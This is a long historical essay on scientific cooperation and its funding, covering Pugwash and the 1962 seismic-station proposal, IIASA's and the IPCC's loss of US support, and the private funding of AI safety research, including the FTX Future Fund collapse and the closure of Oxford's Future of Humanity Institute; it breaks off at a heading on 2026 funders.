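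The suspicion continued after that administration. In 1980 the House intelligence committee received a report that Soviet delegates used Pugwash for propaganda. Rotblat replied in a 1998 lecture that a few Soviet participants had obviously come to push the party line, but that most were genuine scientists and behaved as such. He had known many of them for decades and was well placed to judge, though he was also defending his life's work. His reply answers the charge that the Soviet delegates were impostors, but not the harder objection that even a genuine scientist could attend only while the Soviet leadership saw some advantage in it.

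Britain is a useful comparison because it was not a superpower and was hostile to Pugwash only briefly. Its officials first dismissed Pugwash as a communist front. Once they saw its value, Sachse writes, the Foreign Office tried to influence who joined the British delegation and what they would say. Governments that liked the conferences therefore also put the conferences' independence at risk.

### The sealed seismic stations

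Supporters of Pugwash say it helped bring about the treaty of August 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. One proposal can be used to test that claim, because it can be traced from a Pugwash conference to letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev.

Negotiators had been stuck for years on underground tests because instruments in other countries could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor, which the Soviet Union regarded as a licence to spy. Scientists had worked on the problem in official talks since 1958, when a conference of experts in Geneva compared seismic, acoustic and other ways of detecting tests, according to the National Security Archive.

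At the tenth Pugwash conference, in London from 3 to 7 September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists signed a statement proposing automatic seismic stations. The Federation of American Scientists newsletter (FAS, 1962) explained that the equipment, sealed in boxes, would record tremors without staff. An international authority would periodically receive the boxes to check them and analyse the records. Stations inside the country under suspicion would pick up signals that distant ones missed, so the six scientists hoped that the authority would need very few inspections.

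Khrushchev took up the idea three weeks later. In his letter of 28 September, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), he offered to accept two or three automatic stations on Soviet soil and others near the borders. He noted that prominent Americans at the conference had approved, and used their approval to support his offer: "So it appears that the scientists are already in agreement." Kennedy went through the letter with his advisers the next day. In *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, from the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, he objected that Khrushchev's suggested pause in underground testing would be unpoliced, and the diplomat Llewellyn Thompson asked whether the automatic stations would change that.

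Kennedy replied politely in October. He wrote in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that the suggestions deserved intensive development, but that his scientists wanted inspections and many more than two or three stations. The two leaders' positions then changed as follows.

| Date | Writer | Stations on Soviet soil | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September 1962 | Khrushchev | two or three | none offered |
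| October 1962 | Kennedy | many more | a "modest number" |
| 19 December 1962 | Khrushchev | three | two or three |
| 28 December 1962 | Kennedy | several near Kamchatka, several near Tashkent | eight to ten |
| 7 January 1963 | Khrushchev | three, with two relocated | two or three |

The technical objections were serious. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), written in December, Kennedy pointed out that the three sites Khrushchev had picked lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes. Stations there would detect more tremors but would do little to show which were natural. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that a useful system would need a very large number of boxes and people to service them, and that a cheat might tamper with the readings, and he still wanted inspections (Hansard, 1962).

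The two sides also quarrelled over what each had already conceded. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had mentioned two to four inspections, while Dean reported mentioning only eight to ten. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963), Dean addressed another Soviet claim, that he had agreed to three stations and three inspections. Washington later lowered its demand to seven or eight inspections, according to an MP's question in Hansard's *nuclear tests*, and Moscow stayed at three. The treaty of August 1963 did not cover underground tests. It needed no stations or inspectors because both governments already trusted their own means of detecting tests everywhere else.

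The Pugwash proposal reached both leaders within a month and occupied them for half a year, but it did not shape the treaty they signed. Kennedy had outlined that treaty in his October letter, which suggested banning the three kinds of test that could be detected and continuing talks on the fourth, underground testing. In September Khrushchev had refused such a ban unless underground testing also stopped during the talks. By the following August he had dropped that condition. Agreement on the proposed stations cannot have been the reason, because the two sides never reached one.

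The episode also endangered the scientists, because Khrushchev used their private agreement as a bargaining chip, as though the Americans who signed it had committed their country. Kennedy had to disown the American signatories in December, writing that they had spoken as individuals, that none had consulted responsible officials, and that "none were seismologists".

The leaders disagreed about who had proposed the unmanned stations. Khrushchev credited two British scientists, Edward Bullard and William Penney, Macmillan credited the six signatories, and Kennedy had heard that the proposal was Soviet. FAS noted that the United States had itself suggested unmanned stations in earlier negotiations, as a supplement to manned posts and inspectors. Each leader seems to have favoured the origin that suited him, since Khrushchev could accept a British idea without appearing to retreat, and Kennedy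 had no obligation to accept a Soviet one.

By December the argument had reached the newspapers. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 117635* describes Rotblat's draft letter to the *New York Times*, written after Henry Kissinger disputed Russell's account of the scheme. Rotblat asked to correct the record while following the agreed procedure for public comment on the conferences. Confidentiality let Soviet and American scientists talk freely, but it also made it awkward to prove afterwards what they had agreed.

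### What historians accept and dispute

Most historians accept that Pugwash gave scientists, and later government advisers, a way to talk across the Cold War divide when official talks had stalled. Wiesner, for instance, got to know Evgenii Fedorov, who had led the Soviet experts at Geneva in 1958. Sachse regards such contacts as instrumental in keeping test-ban efforts going through the Berlin and Cuban crises. Kraft and Sachse quote Emanuel Adler, who called Pugwash a "switchboard", and Bernd Kubbig, who called its scientists "icebreakers" in the preparation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. They also report Kai-Henrik Barth's stronger view that the conferences produced ideas that shaped policy, above all on the test ban and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

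The disagreement is over whether governments did anything differently as a result. In Sachse's summary, Paul Rubinson argues that scientists on both sides, including those at Pugwash, helped to preserve the logic of deterrence and to make a complete test ban impossible. On that view, they had influence, but not the kind they intended. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) mentions harsher critics who regard Western campaigners for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. It also explains that the question remains open because many records are still secret and an informal channel leaves little on paper.

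Participants' claims need checking for the same reason. The Pugwash Newsletter (1964) said there was "little doubt" that Pugwash discussions had inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal to let each superpower keep a small number of missiles during the first stage of disarmament. The physicist Bernard Feld, who was active in Pugwash, had welcomed the proposal within days in a letter to the *New York Times*. He wrote that it resembled an idea promoted by a great many Western advocates of arms control, and he did not mention Pugwash. The idea may have reached Moscow through the conferences, but it could also have arrived in other ways.

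The sealed stations suggest that talks of this kind can quickly put an option in front of leaders and give a leader who wants to move a respectable reason to do so. The talks did not close the gap between three inspections and seven, because it had more to do with espionage and votes in the American Senate than with seismology. Haas expected experts to matter most when governments are unsure of their interests, and by 1962 both governments knew fairly clearly what they wanted on inspection.

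### Seismometers near the test sites, 1986

In December 1961 Pauling had also suggested that Khrushchev invite American and British seismologists to work with Soviet ones. A private American group did something close to that nearly 25 years later. By then governments had set up East-West scientific bodies such as IIASA, but no American had yet placed a seismometer beside a Soviet test site.

In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the grounds that a halt would be difficult to verify. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a New York environmental organisation, then negotiated with Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and adviser to Gorbachev. The two organisations signed an agreement in Moscow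 on 28 May 1986. American scientists would install three monitoring stations around the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists would take part in running three around the American site in Nevada.

Private foundations and individual donors paid the American share of the costs. American university seismologists supplied the expertise, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences provided the sites and local support. Governments had argued about seismic stations of this kind since before 1962. The project's first station began recording in July 1986, about six weeks after the agreement was signed, at Karkaralinsk, roughly 200 kilometres from the test site.

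The instruments measured background noise in the ground and the waves from earthquakes and blasting. Those readings show how small an explosion a nearby station could detect, which was the technical question behind the old dispute over inspections. The hard, quiet rock of Kazakhstan carried high-frequency waves well, which supported the case that a small number of stations could detect quite small tests. American officials also could no longer argue that Moscow would never let foreigners monitor the area, because foreigners were already monitoring it.

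None of this could have happened without official permission. Kazakhstan's test region was closed to foreigners, and Velikhov had to overcome objections from the Soviet military. The Americans needed export licences for their equipment, and their government made it difficult for the Soviet seismologists who were to visit Nevada to get visas. Most of the money and skill that any one foundation or university supplied could have come from another, but there was no substitute for Gorbachev's consent.

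That consent also had limits. In February 1987, after the United States had continued testing, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing at Semipalatinsk, and the Soviet authorities had the American instruments switched off during the tests. That September the stations did record chemical explosions that Soviet scientists had set off to calibrate them.

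## Two bodies that lost American support: IIASA and the IPCC, 1972 to 2026

By 1986, when American seismologists set up their instruments in Kazakhstan, a larger group of scientists from both blocs had worked together for more than a decade at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Laxenburg, near Vienna. The American government withdrew its support from IIASA in 1982 and from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the best-known assessment body, in 2025. American scientific societies stepped in both times, but they could do more for IIASA because its members are academies, while the IPCC's are governments.

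### Why academies joined in place of states

President Lyndon Johnson's advisers proposed an East-West institute in 1966 to build bridges to the Soviet bloc. Johnson gave the negotiations to McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser, who was by then president of the Ford Foundation. Bundy's counterpart in Moscow was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official and the son-in-law of the Soviet premier. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald 1998), a history by a member of the institute's staff, covers the six years of talks. The negotiators chose systems analysis as the institute's subject. This is the use of mathematical models to plan and run large undertakings such as factories, cities and hospitals. The Americans led the field, and the Soviets wanted to learn it. Both sides agreed early to leave out military questions.

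East Germany was the main obstacle. The American and West German governments did not recognise it as a state, and Brooks and McDonald (1997) write that neither would pay for an institute that included it. The Soviet Union wanted it treated equally. In June 1968 Gvishiani pulled out of a planning meeting at the University of Sussex, officially because of tension over Berlin but really because the British had invited West Germans and no East Germans. The negotiators therefore made the institute non-governmental. Its members would be academies and similar organisations, so the US National Academy of Sciences could join alongside an East German academy without the American government recognising East Germany. This also suited Gvishiani because it largely kept the Soviet Foreign Ministry out of the project.

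East Germany's membership also affected the choice of legal seat. The Americans wanted London or Paris, where they expected to recruit better researchers, and the Soviets wanted neutral Vienna. Austria offered money for the buildings and relief from taxes and customs duties. France could match the tax relief only through an agreement between governments, which neither the United States nor West Germany would sign while an East German body was a founding member.

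Twelve member organisations signed the charter in London in October 1972. An American, Howard Raiffa of Harvard, became director, and Gvishiani chaired the council, where each bloc had an effective veto. The negotiators had agreed that the American and Soviet members would each pay a third of the $3 million budget and the other ten would split the rest. That gives a Herfindahl index of 0.23, equivalent to about four equal funders. This figure understates the institute's risk, because either superpower could withdraw a third of the money in one decision and give the other a reason to do the same.

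Mutual suspicion slowed the work at first. Every cheque Raiffa signed also needed the signature of his Soviet deputy, who was often in Moscow. Bundy helped him get round this with a discretionary fund from the Ford Foundation. The council topped up the fund from the institute's own money whenever Raiffa asked. Soviet officials sent lists of candidates for research posts, and Raiffa could reject everyone on a list and wait for another. By the end of his three-year term, he could recruit Soviet scientists without a list.

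### Washington stops paying

In 1981 the new Reagan administration proposed to halve the budget of the National Science Foundation's (NSF) international division, which paid the American dues. The division chose to cut IIASA, citing other priorities, a lack of Soviet reciprocity and poor research. Congress restored the money for 1982, but the administration removed it again from the next budget and added national security to its reasons. In March 1982 the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, confirmed the "complete withdrawal of support" in a letter. He mentioned Soviet abuse of the institute and the imposition of martial law in Poland.

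Some of these reasons are weaker than others. General Jaruzelski declared martial law in Poland in December 1981, but the NSF's director had already told the secretary of state in October that the agency would not pay beyond 1982, so martial law can't explain the original decision. His memorandum, the National Science Foundation's *U.S. Withdrawal from IIASA* (1981), cited "budget stringencies and other priorities". It also referred to a classified memorandum of 15 September on the same subject, so officials were discussing withdrawal in secret months before the administration added security to its public case. As for the quality of the research, the NSF's outside reviewers in the 1970s had found weak projects as well as good ones, and the NSF kept funding the institute.

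The security case for withdrawal is harder to judge. In 1981 a British magazine accused the institute's Soviet secretary, Arkady Belozerov, of spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it, resigned at once and went home. IIASA did no confidential research, and Raiffa had made a point of never locking his office, so a spy had no secrets to steal there, although he could have used the job as cover for work elsewhere. The National Academy of Sciences read the classified documents and still thought it should remain a member. Years later, McDonald found that some former officials believed the secret evidence fully justified the withdrawal, while others called it an embarrassment to American intelligence.

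### Another academy takes the seat

The National Academy gave notice that it would leave at the end of 1982. No government was a member of the institute, so Washington's decision did not end American membership, and any suitable organisation could take over the seat. The previous December, supporters of the institute had formed a planning group chaired by Charles Maechling, a lawyer from the original negotiations. The White House had promised the group that it would neither help nor hinder them. Raiffa approached the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society, whose council voted that summer to take on the membership, and the transfer took effect on 1 January 1983.

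For 1983 the American Academy raised $1.15 million, 57% of its dues, mostly from foundations and companies. Some gifts were small. The Mellon Foundation's *American Academy of Arts and Sciences* lists a $20,000 grant that June to send Americans to the institute's summer programme for young scientists.

The founding formula, under which the United States paid a third of the dues, allows a rough estimate of the loss. If that share was unchanged, the government's withdrawal put a third of the dues at risk, and private donations reduced the gap to about 14% of the total. The American share had probably shrunk, because five more countries had joined by 1977. If each paid as much as the original small members, the American share was 29% and the gap 12%. McDonald puts the Soviet dues for 1982, which matched the American ones, at $1.92 million. Donella Meadows, an American systems scientist and newspaper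 columnist, put the cancelled allocation at $2.3 million.

Other members then reconsidered. Britain's Royal Society left, citing the American decision and a "lack of intellectual merit" in the research plan, though it later took back the second reason. Meadows wrote that Reagan had talked Margaret Thatcher into the withdrawal. Because countries held membership through academies, another body could legally take over Britain's place, as in the United States. The Fellowship of Engineering offered to do so but could not find the money, and Britain lost its place. McDonald credits the survival of the American membership to large private foundations that already had programmes in the institute's fields, and writes that no other member organisation ever survived a complete loss of government funding.

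The institute came closest to collapse in 1982, when the Soviet Union took a high-level decision to withdraw. Soviet officials had asked why they should pay if Washington did not. Gvishiani, the institute's well-connected chairman, gathered party secretaries to lobby his new superior, Guri Marchuk, who was hesitant at first. Marchuk then persuaded Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, who became Soviet leader that November. Had they failed, the Soviet Union would have left, and the institute would have lost another third of its founding income, along with its purpose.

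### Ten years on private money

The clearest loss was a programme that brought in American industry. It began in 1979 and ended with the change of policy, although several of the companies kept giving money. The council also lost some control over its research programme. Members were supposed to pay regular dues that the council could spend as it chose, but much of the American money now came for particular projects. McDonald notes that other members would also have liked to pay less and choose which projects to fund. By 1987 the American Academy was paying about half of what it owed, most of the Eastern European members had cut their hard-currency payments in proportion, and the council rewrote the scale of dues to match.

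Federal money returned slowly. In October 1985 the American Academy asked the NSF for $500,000 for six projects, and the National Security Council rejected the request 17 months later. Later requests brought in $455,000 for 1987, $550,000 for 1988 and $845,000 for 1989. Security clearance made each review last more than a year.

The institute did some of its most useful work in this period. Its acid rain model, RAINS, estimates how emissions in one country damage soils and lakes in others. From 1986, European and North American governments used the model in negotiations under their air pollution convention. In the mid-1980s, the institute's researchers also set the standard for estimating how global warming affects farming.

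In 1989 a committee of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences told the State Department that the academy would leave IIASA unless the government restored full dues by the end of the year. That autumn the Berlin Wall fell, and delegates at a conference in the Netherlands criticised the United States for refusing targets on greenhouse gases. President George H. W. Bush wanted research on what cutting emissions would cost, and in December he decided that the United States would take part in IIASA again. The academy's *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis* dates the return of full federal funding to 1992 and the National Academies' return as the American member to 2003.

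The National Academy of Sciences still holds the US seat at IIASA, and IIASA states that the NSF supports the Academy's contribution. The National Academies' *U.S. Committee for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)* lists the committee that represents the country there as active. In January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the government to leave 66 organisations, including the IPCC but not IIASA.

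### Who writes an IPCC report and who approves it

McDonald traces some of the ideas and connections behind the IPCC to IIASA's early environmental research. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the panel in 1988, and its secretariat is in Geneva. Its 195 member governments each decide how much, if anything, to pay into its trust fund. Three working groups review published studies: one on the physical science of climate, one on its effects and how to adapt to them, and one on cutting emissions. Each round of reports takes five to seven years.

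Governments first agree on an outline for each report. Member governments, observer organisations and the panel's Bureau (a committee of elected scientists) then nominate authors, according to EnviroNews Nigeria, and the Bureau chooses among the nominees. The authors are volunteers. Outside experts and governments comment on their drafts. Finally, delegates from member governments meet the authors for several days and go through the summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects to any sentence.

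Scientists and governments both gain from this approval process. According to the German news agency report *Klimawandel* (2026) in Rhein-Zeitung, all governments treat a summary's findings as an accepted factual basis once the delegates have approved it. A delegate in a climate negotiation can hardly dispute a sentence that his own government approved a year earlier. In return, each government gets a say over the wording. Aditi Mukherji, an author of the sixth report, insisted in *As world gasps over Trump-Zelenskyy clash, IPCC meet minus US ponders climate* (The Telegraph India) that "authors hold the final pen" and refuse changes that are scientifically wrong.

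Her defence covers false statements but not omissions. In Berlin in April 2014, governments removed the charts of emissions by country income level from a summary, because richer developing countries feared demands for larger cuts. The shortened summary contained nothing untrue, and the material stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition the United States declined to back, avoids this problem because governments do not approve its text, but for the same reason no government has to stand by it.

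### The replacement of Robert Watson

Before 2025, the best-known American intervention in the IPCC concerned its chair, Robert Watson. Watson, a British-born atmospheric chemist who had worked for NASA and in the Clinton White House, became chair in 1997 and spoke bluntly about the human causes of warming. On 6 February 2001, less than three weeks after George W. Bush became president, the ExxonMobil lobbyist Randy Randol sent the White House a memorandum that included the question "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" The Natural Resources Defense Council obtained the memorandum under freedom of information law and published it in April 2002.

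That month the State Department backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, against Watson. Governments voted in Geneva on 19 April, and Pachauri won by 76 votes to 49. The administration had done what the oil company requested 14 months earlier, but it is less certain that the company caused this. A new administration that had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set limits on rich countries' emissions, had its own reasons to dislike Watson. The United States also had only one vote. Many developing countries wanted one of their own to be chair for the first time, and some would have supported Pachauri whatever Washington did.

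The IPCC's next report, in 2007, was no milder. It called the warming of the climate "unequivocal", and Pachauri became an outspoken campaigner for cuts in emissions. The IPCC shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize. A chair runs meetings and speaks for the panel, but hundreds of authors write the text. Removing one prominent person therefore affected the IPCC much less than Eaton's departure might have affected Pugwash in 1958, when his staff typed the papers.

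### The American exit

In late February 2025 the Trump administration barred American officials from the IPCC's plenary in Hangzhou, China, where governments were to settle the outlines of the seventh report. Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist and co-chair of the working group on cutting emissions, had to cancel her trip. The administration also ended the contract for that group's technical support unit, the small staff that organises its authors and drafts. During Trump's first term American delegates had still attended climate meetings, though less prominently.

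The formal exit followed on 7 January 2026. Trump directed the government to leave bodies he considered contrary to American interests, in a memorandum printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The administration said that many of these bodies promoted "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs", according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026). These objections fit a climate treaty better than a panel that makes no policy, although IPCC findings do inform the treaty's negotiations.

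American universities and scientific societies had already found a way to keep American authors in the reports. In the spring of 2025, while nominations were open but the government was making none, a group of universities with observer status formed the U.S. Academic Alliance for the IPCC, hosted by the American Geophysical Union. They invited American scientists to apply and, as observers, sent the names to the panel. In August the panel appointed 664 authors from more than 100 countries, according to the IPCC's draft record of its next plenary, and scientists at American institutions were among them.

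This took months, whereas IIASA's supporters had needed a year to arrange a new member. The alliance was using an existing route, and authors need expertise more than a government's approval. But the alliance could not give authors everything a government would have provided. Much of the trust fund goes on travel for scientists from developing countries, so Americans need other funding for their travel, and a university consortium can forward a list of names more easily than it can rebuild a working group's staff.

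### Money and deadlines at the end of 2026

The United States had supplied almost as large a share of the IPCC's money as of IIASA's. American payments made up 30% of all contributions since the panel began, about $67 million, according to a calculation by the specialist news site Carbon Brief that Holger Douglas (2026) cites in *IPCC*. Douglas writes for a German group that campaigns against mainstream climate science, but he credits his figures to Carbon Brief and the IPCC's secretariat. The Turkish newspaper Ekonomim reports in *İklim krizinin bilimsel hafızasını tutan IPCC, finansman kriziyle karşı karşıya* that the United States paid an average of about $1.7 million a year under Joe Biden and nothing in the first half of 2025.

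By October 2026, according to the secretariat, governments were giving 3.5 million Swiss francs a year and the panel needed at least 5.8 million to finish the seventh report. At late-2026 exchange rates, the old American payment was worth about 1.5 million francs, so it would have closed a little over three-fifths of the gap. The rest of the gap has other causes. The panel was already spending more than it received in 2024, while Biden was still in office. Without new money, its reserves could run out by the end of 2028.

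To save money, officials have considered holding meetings online, cutting travel and hiring, and spending less on editing and translation. Richard Klein, a scientist who has worked on IPCC reports since 1994, expects more pressure on volunteer authors and fewer experts from developing countries. No private foundation has supported the IPCC the way several supported IIASA. One reason may be that its members would hesitate to let private donors pay for a report that governments are supposed to own.

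The other dispute is over whether all three working groups' reports should be ready by late 2028, when governments will take stock of their progress under the Paris climate agreement. The European Union, small island states and many others want them by then. India, Saudi Arabia and Russia have led the opposition and proposed 2029, arguing that poorer countries need more time to review drafts and contribute their own research. That is a fair point, since many of the panel's volunteers are overworked, but the least developed countries mostly want the earlier date. The dispute began in early 2024, so the American exit did not cause it. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* describes a compromise that would have delayed approval of two reports by one and two months, to July and September 2028. Opponents rejected that compromise too.

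The talks in Hangzhou ran more than a day over time, and delegates agreed only that work could continue without a final deadline, Dawn reported in *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing*. In Bangkok in March 2026, they again failed to agree on a deadline. They also postponed a review of the panel's working rules. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, some delegates had asked for a comprehensive review with no end date. In Addis Ababa that October, the dispute spread to the 2027 budget. Germany, France, the Netherlands, Panama and Belize complained that other delegations were holding agreed spending "hostage". The session ended without a decision after some delegates from developing countries and small islands had left to catch flights.

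Nearly 120 of the 664 authors then signed an open letter promising to continue their work (UA.News, *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock*, citing Climate Home News). They pointed out that an assessment cannot serve its purpose if it is published after the decisions it should inform. Meanwhile, the working groups kept drafting.

The governments met again online in December and agreed on a budget early on the 4th. It comes to about 10 million francs, according to La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*. A French diplomatic source told the paper that opponents of the 2028 date had first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work. They gave up when countries from five continents opposed them and China, which had previously sided with them on timing, joined the majority. The budget only authorizes spending, so if contributions stay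 at 3.5 million francs a year, most of the 10 million will have to come from reserves. According to UA.News, the delegates also postponed funding for some of the meetings that the main reports need, and left the timetable to be decided at a plenary in Singapore in March 2027.

At the end of 2026, the IPCC had its authors and a year's budget but no agreed date for its main reports. The United States had withdrawn its money and delegates, but the governments that stayed came closer than the US withdrawal did to stopping the work. They could do so because the panel decides by consensus wherever it can. Their power to block is greater when money is short, because a panel with full reserves can wait longer for a budget dispute to be settled.

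### What the substitutes could not supply

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over a full membership of IIASA in 1983, with a council seat and a vote. It could not bring the U.S. government's attention, but that may not have been a great loss, because McDonald found little evidence that whatever understanding scientists gained at Laxenburg systematically reached policymakers in any member country. The main exception is the acid rain model, which governments adopted because it was useful in a negotiation they had already begun.

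The alliance of American universities has no such seat in the IPCC. As an observer, it can nominate authors and comment on drafts, but it cannot approve a summary or a budget. Even if dozens of American scientists help write the seventh report, an American negotiator will still be able to say that the US government never accepted it, because no learned society can accept it on the government's behalf.

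The value of the consent is open to doubt. American delegates approved the summaries of the sixth report between 2021 and 2023, and the next administration left the panel within three years of the last approval. Approval does not bind a government that has decided to leave. It has more effect on governments that stay in the talks and would find it awkward to deny what they have signed. The American absence therefore matters most if the United States later wants to negotiate over emissions again.

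The United States could rejoin the IPCC more easily than it did IIASA, where full federal funding took ten years to return. IPCC membership is open to any member of the United Nations, so a later president could send a delegation to the next plenary. But on the timetable that most members want, governments would approve all three reports before the next American president takes office in January 2029. If India, Saudi Arabia and Russia get the delay they want, a new administration could help approve at least some of them.

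## How AI safety research came to depend on a few funders and cities, 2014 to 2026

IIASA and the IPCC got most of their money from governments, whereas research on the safety of advanced AI grew mainly on private donations, many of them from people who had become rich in technology. Those donations let the field expand before governments took much interest in it, but also made it depend on the wealth and opinions of very few people. In November 2022, the company behind one of the field's largest funds collapsed in a fraud.

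### The first donors

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, published a bestseller, *Superintelligence*. The book warned that building a machine far more capable than people would probably be humanity's final act, whether the outcome was good or bad. Bostrom had run the university's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) since 2005. Few other people studied the subject full time.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new American charity, brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to discuss the technology's long-term risks. Elon Musk attended and pledged $10 million within two weeks. That July the charity divided about $7 million among 37 research teams. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre shared between Oxford and Cambridge. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), Ough calls Musk's donation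 the first major funding for AI safety work, and adds that Musk's enthusiasm later became a hazard to FHI's reputation, much as Cyrus Eaton's had been to Pugwash.

The same charity held a second meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of those present. One was that developers should cooperate so that nobody cut corners on safety. The principles were not binding, and the meetings probably mattered more for introducing academics, company researchers and donors to each other.

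Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, soon overtook Musk as a donor and gave more steadily. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy had added money to the 2015 grants and later became FHI's biggest donor.

The grants went largely to places that already had researchers. Oxford had FHI, and DeepMind had worked in London since 2010. Berkeley had the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and, from 2016, a university centre under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. OpenAI opened in San Francisco at the end of 2015, and some of its former staff founded Anthropic there in 2021. Each new employer gave people another reason to live in the same few cities, because they could change jobs without moving far. Jan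 Leike, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings, went from FHI in Oxford to DeepMind in London, then to OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the FTX Future Fund to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety and pandemic prevention. Most of its money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. According to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023), a Reuters report by Elizabeth Howcroft, the fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, CryptoRank reported. Ough writes that for one summer every other person in the building FHI shared with effective altruist charities seemed to be travelling between Oxford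 and the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning his philanthropy.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's team resigned that week in an open letter that warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (quoted in Fortune, 2022).

Some grantees never received their money, including Korbinian Kettnaker, who had to give up his doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge. Others had been paid but did not know whether they could keep the money, since a bankruptcy court can order recipients to return a failed company's gifts to repay its creditors. Howcroft found researchers trying to return grants before anyone ordered them to. Reuters calculated that university-linked projects had received more than $13 million, and at least 20 researchers at leading universities had grants of over $100,000 each.

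Open Philanthropy was the obvious substitute for the Future Fund. It invited applications from the fund's grantees who worked in fields it supported, including those who wanted to set money aside for FTX's creditors. By its own count, it gave $753,162 to help individuals among them change careers, and it listed its grants to stranded organisations separately. But it also paused most of its other grants for long-term causes, except for urgent requests, existing commitments and core grantees who would otherwise have had to disrupt their work.

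After the loss of the Future Fund, the other large funder suddenly faced many more applicants and had good reason to pause and reconsider its standards. But the pause meant that even groups that had never taken FTX money could have their applications delayed. The field as a whole recovered, though too late to help a student who had already left Cambridge. In 2025 the main funders gave roughly four times what the Future Fund had spent by June 2022.

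### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI closed on 16 April 2024, but not for lack of donors. It had begun with a three-year grant, funded by a gift of over £70 million to Oxford from the information technology entrepreneur James Martin. By the late 2010s its philanthropic funding was growing faster than its host, the Faculty of Philosophy, was willing to handle. FHI had become larger than the faculty, and most of the institute's researchers were not philosophers.

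In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "administrative headwinds" in the faculty. The faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first recruits, was more critical in the final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), and the Oxford Times quoted his complaint of "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy". FHI staff had a joke unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into their account. Early in the Covid pandemic, a donor offered to pay for worldwide forecasts of the second wave. The project would have needed outside software engineers, the university could not easily accept the money on those terms, and the worldwide expansion never happened.

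Oxford has given few public reasons for closing FHI. In a statement, it said only that the decision followed one of its regular reviews of how best to organise research. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of staff time to manage the institute.

Former staff partly blamed FHI itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that being uncooperative constantly did it serious harm. The offences were small, such as travelling without a risk assessment or leaving the faculty to pay for a forgotten SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 and argued in his resignation letter that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research group in the same faculty, was still open when Ough wrote, which suggests that the faculty could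 tolerate such a group if it followed the rules.

In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him, investigated, and concluded in August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. It told him the email had nothing to do with FHI's closure. That may be true, since the freeze began more than two years before he published the email, but his suspension left FHI without a director for months when it most needed one to negotiate.

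FHI had also asked Open Philanthropy, its main funder, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, but staff told Ough that the request was poorly received. A donor can withhold money from a university but cannot make it hire people. IIASA could take a new American member because it was a separate organisation, whereas FHI was part of Oxford and needed the university's permission to continue. FHI's leaders discussed moving to the physics faculty, joining a college or leaving the university, but staff valued the Oxford name, and none of these plans was carried out.

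FHI's people found other places to work. Toby Ord went to the Oxford Martin School, which was also founded with James Martin's money. Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, and Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that aims to build safe AI. Others already worked for AI companies, think tanks and governments. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had left FHI and become a separate non-profit before FHI closed. By the test used for the earlier cases, FHI collapsed, but most of its lines of research continued elsewhere.

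### Who pays in 2026

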